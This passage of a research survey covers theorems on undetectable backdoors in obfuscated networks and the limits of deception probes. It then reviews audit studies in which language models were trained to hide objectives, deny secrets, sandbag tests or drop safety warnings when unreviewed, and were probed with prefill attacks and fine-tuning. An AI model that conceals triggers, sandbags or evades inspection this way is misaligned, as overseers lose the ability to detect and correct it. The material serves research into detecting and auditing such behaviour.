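*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the guarantee to networks trained by any method, provided that the honest developer also obfuscates the finished network before releasing it, for example to protect trade secrets or training data. If one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist, a dishonest developer can then deliver a network with a non-replicable backdoor that no efficient inspector can detect, even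 with access to all the weights.

The condition matters because the inspector compares the network with what an honest developer would have released. If honest developers release their networks unobfuscated, an obfuscated one stands out, and the theorem gives no guarantee. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

These theorems also limit what an inspector can certify. Suppose a training method always produces robust classifiers, whose answers never change when someone alters an input slightly. If the method has an undetectable backdoor, there are networks that no efficient inspector can tell apart from these robust classifiers, but that give a wrong answer on some slightly altered version of every input. An efficient inspector in this case can't establish robustness from queries or weights, even though robustness depends only on the function a network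 computes.

### Why the results agree

The backdoor theorems don't contradict the existence of unobfuscatable families, because the two kinds of result cover different functions and different sets of implementations:

| | Unobfuscatable function | Network with an undetectable backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | Some specially designed ones | Some specially designed ones |
| Implementations | Every implementation | The one the developer releases |
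| What the inspector wants to know | The secret | Whether there is a backdoor |
| An efficient inspector with the code | Always finds it | Does hardly better than guessing |

The results would conflict only if the same fact about the same function were both readable from every implementation and hidden in one of them. Neither kind of theorem covers all functions. The unobfuscatable families show that some functions have no implementation that hides everything queries don't reveal, and the backdoor theorems show that weights don't always reveal what a network does.

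The right-hand column also depends on the implementation. A careless developer could write the backdoor key into idle neurons, where anyone reading the weights could find it, without changing the function the network computes. An unobfuscatable secret can be read from any implementation of its function, however careful the developer is.

A single network can contain both kinds of secret. Suppose a selector bit switches between a member of an unobfuscatable family and an independently built network with an undetectable backdoor. An inspector with the weights can extract the first part's secret and still be unable to detect the backdoor in the second.

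### From hard to query to hard to read

Suppose a network misbehaves whenever a pseudorandom function with a one-bit output returns 1. About half of all inputs are then triggers, but no efficient algorithm that only queries the network can predict whether a new input is one of them. This does not imply that the rule is also hidden from someone who can read the weights.

In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) applies this reasoning to probes, which researchers use to detect deception in language models. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, the values its neurons take on a given input. The paper concerns models that have come to treat harmful behaviour as right and so may show no internal sign of conflict. Haralambiev proves that if a pseudorandom function determines which inputs are triggers, no efficient algorithm with query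 access can predict whether a new input is a trigger noticeably better than chance. This holds for the same reason that no pseudorandom function can be learned from queries.

Haralambiev then extends the result to probes. He argues that the activations can be computed efficiently from the input, so a successful probe would give an efficient algorithm for predicting the triggers. But computing the activations requires the weights, which contain the function's key, and pseudorandomness guarantees nothing against an algorithm that has the key. For example, if one neuron holds the function's output, a probe that reads that neuron is always right.

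Haralambiev acknowledges the gap in a note on his model. He treats the network's computation of the trigger as an oracle that the inspector can only query, which assumes that the weights effectively obfuscate that computation. He writes that a formal argument about the weights would require indistinguishability obfuscation, and he leaves that step as a conjecture.

The unobfuscatable pseudorandom function shows that we can't complete the argument for every pseudorandom function by assuming that the developer disguises the neuron well enough. Let H be such a function with 128-bit outputs, and let F(x, i) be the i-th bit of H(x). Then F is also pseudorandom. If a network approves a request when F returns 1 and refuses it when F returns 0, a querier can't predict its answer to a new request.

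Someone with the weights can combine 128 copies of the network, one for each value of i, into a circuit that computes H. They can then run the extractor on this circuit to obtain the key, which gives them the complete rule for which inputs are triggers. This works no matter how the developer has rewritten the weights, as long as the network still computes the same function.

In this example, the function is pseudorandom and the triggers can't be predicted from queries, but someone with the weights can recover the rule. So hardness for someone with only query access doesn't imply hardness for someone with the weights. Proving the latter requires a further premise about the function or its implementation. An indistinguishability obfuscator alone doesn't provide that premise, because its output is another implementation from which the extractor can read the key.

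Haralambiev's experiments don't settle the question either. He trained two versions of a seven-billion-parameter language model to be hostile when users asked about dieting. One just replied with hostility, while the other first wrote a justification that presented the hostility as protecting the user. In the middle layers, where he located the model's intent, a probe flagged the first version as deceptive 96 percent of the time, the second 21 percent, and the unmodified model 33 percent. A second probe, applied after the model had written its response, flagged the first version every time and the second never.

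These results show that particular probes failed on one model. But the trigger was a question about dieting, which anyone can recognise, so it was nothing like a pseudorandom function. The second probe also detected the justifying version every time when Haralambiev, rather than the model, had written the justification. He lists the actual complexity of such triggers as an open question.

### Recognising a trigger on arrival

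Some pseudorandom functions do have implementations that hide what a defender needs. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, use one to prove that code can hide a trigger even from a defender who has the trigger in hand. They define the problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f from a given class, such as all circuits of polynomial size.
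2. A trigger x* is drawn at random from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f and a random input, or f* and x*. The defender also sees the function's full code and has to say which pair it is.

The defender only has to judge one input as it arrives, because Goldwasser and colleagues had shown that searching a network for an unknown backdoor can be infeasible. The trigger x* is random because otherwise the attacker could make the two cases identical to the defender. If the attacker could choose f after seeing x*, they could let f be the point function that returns 1 at x* and f* be a point function for some other random input. In both cases, the defender would receive a point function and an input that looked unrelated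 to it.

Christiano and colleagues prove that if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can win noticeably more than half the time against every attacker when attackers may use any polynomial-size circuit. Their proof relies on a puncturable pseudorandom function. A modified version of its key gives the correct value everywhere except at one chosen input, where the true value still looks random. The defender therefore can't tell whether the obfuscated program's answer at that input is the original bit or its opposite. This proof applies to a defender who has the code, and the argument about probes lacks a proof of this kind.

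Christiano and colleagues note that a defender with the original key could easily detect the trigger. If f is an unobfuscatable pseudorandom function, the defender could extract that key from the code of f*, even though f* is wrong at one input. If f* differs from f only at the trigger and the trigger is a uniformly random n-bit string, then f* is wrong at any particular input with probability only 2^−n. That makes it an approximate implementation in the sense of Barak and colleagues, who extend their results on pseudorandom functions to such implementations. The defender could then use the key to compute the correct value at the input received and compare it with the program's answer. An attacker who is free to choose the function would avoid this one, so the theorem about all circuits still holds.

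### When defence is possible

For smaller classes of functions, the defender can do much better. With unlimited computing time, the best defender's chance of error is roughly proportional to ε times the class's VC dimension, up to a maximum of one half. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the chance of error is on the order of one in a thousand.

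To do this, the defender runs the suspect program on about 1/(5ε) random inputs, or 200,000 in the example. The chance that the attacker changed the program's answer on any of them is at most about 20 percent. A learning algorithm then uses these results to predict the program's answer on the input the defender received. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the vote disagrees with the program's actual answer, the defender concludes that the input is a trigger.

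The general method takes exponential time, but it becomes efficient if an efficient algorithm can approximately learn functions in the class from random examples. This defence only runs the program, so access to the code gives no advantage. Christiano and colleagues also construct a class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, in a setting where programs can call a random function. They conjecture that if one-way functions exist, there is also such a class without the random function.

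Their most natural example of a defence that reads the code is for decision trees, which test one input bit after another until they reach a leaf with the answer. When inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to check how many tests the tree makes on the given input. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 2^−60. A random input reaches a leaf at depth 30 or more with probability at most 1,000/2^30, or about one in a million. If the trigger reaches depth a in f and depth b in f*, the two trees disagree on at least a fraction 2^−(a+b) of all inputs, so a + b must be at least 60. Since a is almost certainly below 30, b is above 30, and the defender can reject any input that goes deeper than 30. This check takes one run of the tree, whereas known learning algorithms need many.

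Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic because they examine how the program arrives at its answer. This approach is harder to apply to logical formulas. A defender might look for gates that receive an unusual combination of bits on the suspect input. However, Thomas Read found a formula that differs from a simpler one at a single input, but in which every gate receives every combination of bits at least one time in eight. An equivalent formula with 21 input bits has a part that is active at the trigger but on only about one in a million random inputs. A defender might therefore have to rewrite a formula before its structure reveals the trigger.

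This work is motivated by deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system cooperates when it finds cues that it is in training and stops when they are absent. Christiano and colleagues note that deceptive alignment differs from their setting because nobody draws the trigger at random. The behaviour would come from the network's architecture and training data. They consider it unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything like their obfuscated circuits, though they find it more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in a looser sense. The defender would also have access to the whole training process, which might be enough to find the trigger anyway.

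The theorem shows that no efficient defender can handle every circuit. Haralambiev reads it more broadly, as showing that nobody can catch a model whose triggers are cryptographically hard, but the network built from the unobfuscatable function is a counterexample. Its triggers are cryptographically hard to predict from queries, yet an inspector with its weights can work out all of them.

A defender can also try to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues average a network's answers over random points near the input, which cancels the effect of small alterations to the input if the true answers vary smoothly. The defender has to know roughly how large the alterations can be, because the averaging may not cancel larger ones. According to Christiano and colleagues, concurrent work by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024) gives efficient methods that need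 only query access. If the function is almost linear or almost polynomial, the defender can use these methods to compute a replacement answer that is accurate on average, whether or not the network has a backdoor.

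## What audits with and without access to weights have found

Governments and AI companies have to decide how much of a system outside auditors may see. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that query access isn't enough, because auditors who have the weights can also use interpretability tools and fine-tune the model (train it further). *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit, because queries give concrete evidence about the specific system, work regardless of its internals, and avoid some of the risks of giving auditors more access. The paper leaves open when auditors need more than queries.

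Researchers have since tested how much different kinds of access help auditors. They train a language model to have some hidden behaviour, let investigators look for it, and count how often the investigators find it. In a 2025 audit by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the model had a hidden objective of exploiting the system that scored its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill, and researchers cannot repeat an audit with people who already know the answer. Most later experiments therefore use AI agents as auditors.

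### Where queries did better

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a secret in their answers but deny it when asked. Two were based on Gemma 2 9B. One of these gave hints about a secret word, and the other answered as if it knew whether the user was a man or a woman. The third kind, based on Llama 3.3 70B, followed instructions written in Base64, a standard encoding. A smaller language model then had to guess the secret, with or without a tool. The tests included at least 1,000 exchanges for each kind of model.

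The most effective methods used queries. In a prefill attack, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. In a variant, the model continues the user's side of the conversation. With these methods, the auditor succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on the second and third kinds of model. No method worked well on the secret-word model when the auditor asked about the secret directly.

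Cywiński and colleagues also tried tools that read activations. The logit lens applies the network's last step to a middle layer's activations to show which words they would favour. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into a few features, each with a description of what it responds to. Both tools usually helped, but less than the prefill attacks. A model can refuse to answer without using its secret, so the activations during a refusal often don't contain it.

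Sheshadri and colleagues covered more behaviours and let the auditor investigate for longer. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour has four versions, which combine two ways of instilling it with two ways of training the model not to admit it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each of the 56 models and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent did 16 runs per model with each tool, or 896 runs per tool.

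Using ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. With the three best tools, all of which used only queries, it succeeded in 51.6 to 58.0 percent. In these tools, a second language model wrote many varied prompts for prefill attacks, user-side continuations or plain text completion, and the agent read the results. When the agent had to write these prompts itself, it did no better than with chat.

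None of the tools that read or changed activations did as well as those three. With one that pushed activations in a direction associated with honesty, the agent's success rate fell to 22.3 percent. The altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. Anyone with the weights can also send queries, so in principle the extra access can't make an audit less successful. The lower score reflects how this agent used the tool and doesn't mean that the weights contain less information than the models' answers.

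### Where access to the model helped

Access to weights can appear to help an auditor only because the auditor asked poor questions. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this the elicitation confounder and control for it. They trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. For example, a model might decide whether to buy a car from ten facts, including its colour and horsepower. The rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of those facts. A third of the models learned to explain the true rule, a third learned to give a false explanation that named other facts, and the rest had no training in explaining.

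Every auditor saw a model's answers to the same ten random inputs and had to predict its answers to 90 others. Some also received extra help. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, with a margin of error of about two points.

| Help beyond the ten answers | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
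| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| A search through decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Relevance patching uses the network's internals to estimate how much each fact influenced an answer. It was the best method except when the model explained itself truthfully, in which case asking the model worked better. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. When explanations were absent or false and the auditor saw only three answers instead of ten, relevance patching raised the auditor's score by about ten points. This advantage shrank as the auditor saw more answers.

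The search in the last row lists decision trees that fit the ten answers and combines their predictions by vote, without using the weights or a language model. When explanations were false, it did about as well as relevance patching, so knowing the rule's family helped about as much as access to the network.

Access mattered more in an experiment on sandbagging, in which a model conceals its abilities during a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models, two of which did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a particular cue. A second team of three or four people had to identify those two. In the first phase, the second team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts, and run probes for deception on the activations. The probes pointed to one of the sandbagging models, Cedar, but they also gave false alarms,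 and the team didn't trust them. The team classified one of the five models correctly and named Cedar as the only one fit to deploy.

In the second phase, the team could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer raised Cedar's test scores sharply, and the team raised its estimate of the probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25 to 96 percent. The team still classified only two models correctly, partly because it ran out of time. Training this way also raised the scores of some honest models. Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate how reliable any of the methods is, because they had one team of auditors and ten models, including five from a practice round.

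Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use fine-tuning to look for hidden habits. They made five pairs of models from Qwen3-8B. One model in each pair had a bad habit, such as leaving out safety warnings, but only when its standing instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. Ten kinds of prompt attack, with 100 responses each, failed to distinguish the two models in a pair. They then fine-tuned both models on examples that openly showed the habit, changing only 5 percent of the parameters. In all five pairs, the model that already had the habit showed it more strongly afterwards. They haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

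### What else the auditors had

Some of the success of activation-reading tools comes from how researchers plant the secret. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word model without any unrelated conversations, which biased its activations towards the secret and made the tools unrealistically effective. They later added ten unrelated examples for every example about the secret.

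An auditor may also need more than the weights. In *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), the auditor has to identify which task someone poisoned in a model's training data. Signals from the network's internal states put the right task among the top three for all 108 poisoned models, but only when the auditor could compare those models with clean ones fine-tuned on the same task, which few auditors would have.

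It is also unclear whether results on planted behaviours apply to behaviours that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected surprising behaviours of existing models. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma 3 27B misstated what a function called randomNum(max, min) returns, but it did so in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs a and b. An AI agent then had to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change such a behaviour. Three tools for reading activations gave the agent no advantage over reading the transcript alone, although all three had helped in audits of planted behaviours.

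This is mixed evidence for the policy argument of Casper and colleagues. Training found a sandbagging model that prompting had missed, and relevance patching added a few points. However, the best results in *AuditBench* came from queries that a chat service may not allow, such as ones that include the start of the model's reply. Training doesn't always require handing over the weights either. Kane and colleagues point out that companies already let customers fine-tune models they can't download, and could adapt those services for auditors. So there are useful kinds of access between ordinary chat and having the weights.

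### Could a better prompt have found the secret?

For an unobfuscatable family, no efficient querier can find the secret, whatever queries they choose. An audit, by contrast, compares access to the weights only with the prompts that someone tried.

One model in *AuditBench* was biased against AI regulation. The agent discovered this in only one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, but in 15 with two of the query tools. If Sheshadri and colleagues had compared only chat and the autoencoder, their results might have misleadingly suggested that only activations reveal the bias.

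A prompt could also bring out the habits that Kane and colleagues planted. One sentence stating that nobody would review the answers was enough. They report a similar habit that nobody planted, in which Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code. Their test prompts did not reveal this before fine-tuning, but a large automated search by Chowdhury and colleagues had found prompts that cause it.

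The sandbagging models are a harder case, because a cue can be as difficult to guess as a password. But the auditors only needed evidence that a model could do better than it did, not the cue itself. In the practice round, which used simpler models, reading transcripts was enough to catch one of the two sandbagging models.

### Did the method work for every implementation?

The extractor for an unobfuscatable family works on every program for the function. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether interpretability tools work as consistently across models that behave alike. The researchers trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any military context. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The four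 main tools they tested still usually did much better on some versions of a quirk than on others. When the researchers trained a fresh model to imitate the answers of one with the quirk, the tools generally did far worse on the copy than on the original.

The results in *AuditBench* also depended on training. Averaged over all tools, the agent found the behaviour in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest of the four versions and 22.2 percent on the hardest. The best query tool succeeded in 86.6 percent of runs on the easiest version, but on the hardest no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

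Two programs for the same function give the same response to every query, apart from randomness in how a language model picks its words. The variation in the query results therefore suggests that the four versions, which share one behaviour, don't compute the same function. An extractor only has to work on programs for the same function, so a tool that fails on one version could still be an extractor for another.

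A more direct reason to think that a tool like the logit lens is not an extractor is that a developer could scramble the activations in the middle layers and unscramble them before the last one, without changing any output. The logit lens applies the network's last step to the scrambled activations, so it would return nonsense. An inspector might be able to adapt the tool to the scrambled network, but the extractor of Barak and colleagues works without being adapted.

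One of the honest models in the sandbagging experiment happened to compute the same function as Llama 3.1 8B, because it was a copy with extra layers that did nothing. The auditors had the original for comparison and knew the original was honest, although the rules forbade them to work out which model each of the five audited models came from. They estimated a 95 percent probability that the copy was sandbagging.

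### Was there a proof that queries must fail?

None of these experiments comes with such a proof. Zhong and colleagues do prove a limit on how much a tool can help. Let D be the queries and answers the auditor already has, V the model's explanation, X a new input, Y the model's answer to it, and W the output of the tool. Then W can raise the best possible accuracy in predicting Y by at most

√( ½ I(Y; W | D, V, X) ).

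Here I is the conditional mutual information, the information that W adds about Y for someone who already has D, V and X. If W adds 0.005 nats, or about 0.007 bits, accuracy can rise by at most 5 percentage points.

This is an upper limit on the tool's advantage for one fixed set of queries. Proving that queries must fail would require a lower limit that holds for every set an efficient querier could choose. No such limit can hold for the rules in *Pando*, because each rule contains at most 15 tests and a querier with enough well-chosen inputs could learn it completely.

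The formula also assumes predictors with unlimited computing time, but the advantage in an unobfuscatable family can be purely computational. If the answers already determine a pseudorandom function's key, a tool that reads the key from the weights adds no information, so the formula gives an advantage of zero. Yet no efficient predictor could find the key from the answers alone.

An audit can't replace a proof, however many random prompts fail. The auditors can only put an upper limit on how common successful prompts are in the collection they sampled, and they learn nothing about prompts outside it. The theorem covers all efficient queriers, including those using methods nobody has invented yet.

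The theorem is also about a function drawn at random from a family rather than one fixed model, since a querier could have a fixed model's secret built in. Researchers who audit a single trained model can measure how many hours, prompts or training runs each method needs, which may be most of what an auditor with a deadline cares about. To prove that every efficient querier fails, they would need to know how someone randomly chose the secret and why it is hard to find. The designer of an unobfuscatable family builds in both the random choice and the difficulty, but the researchers who trained these models did not.
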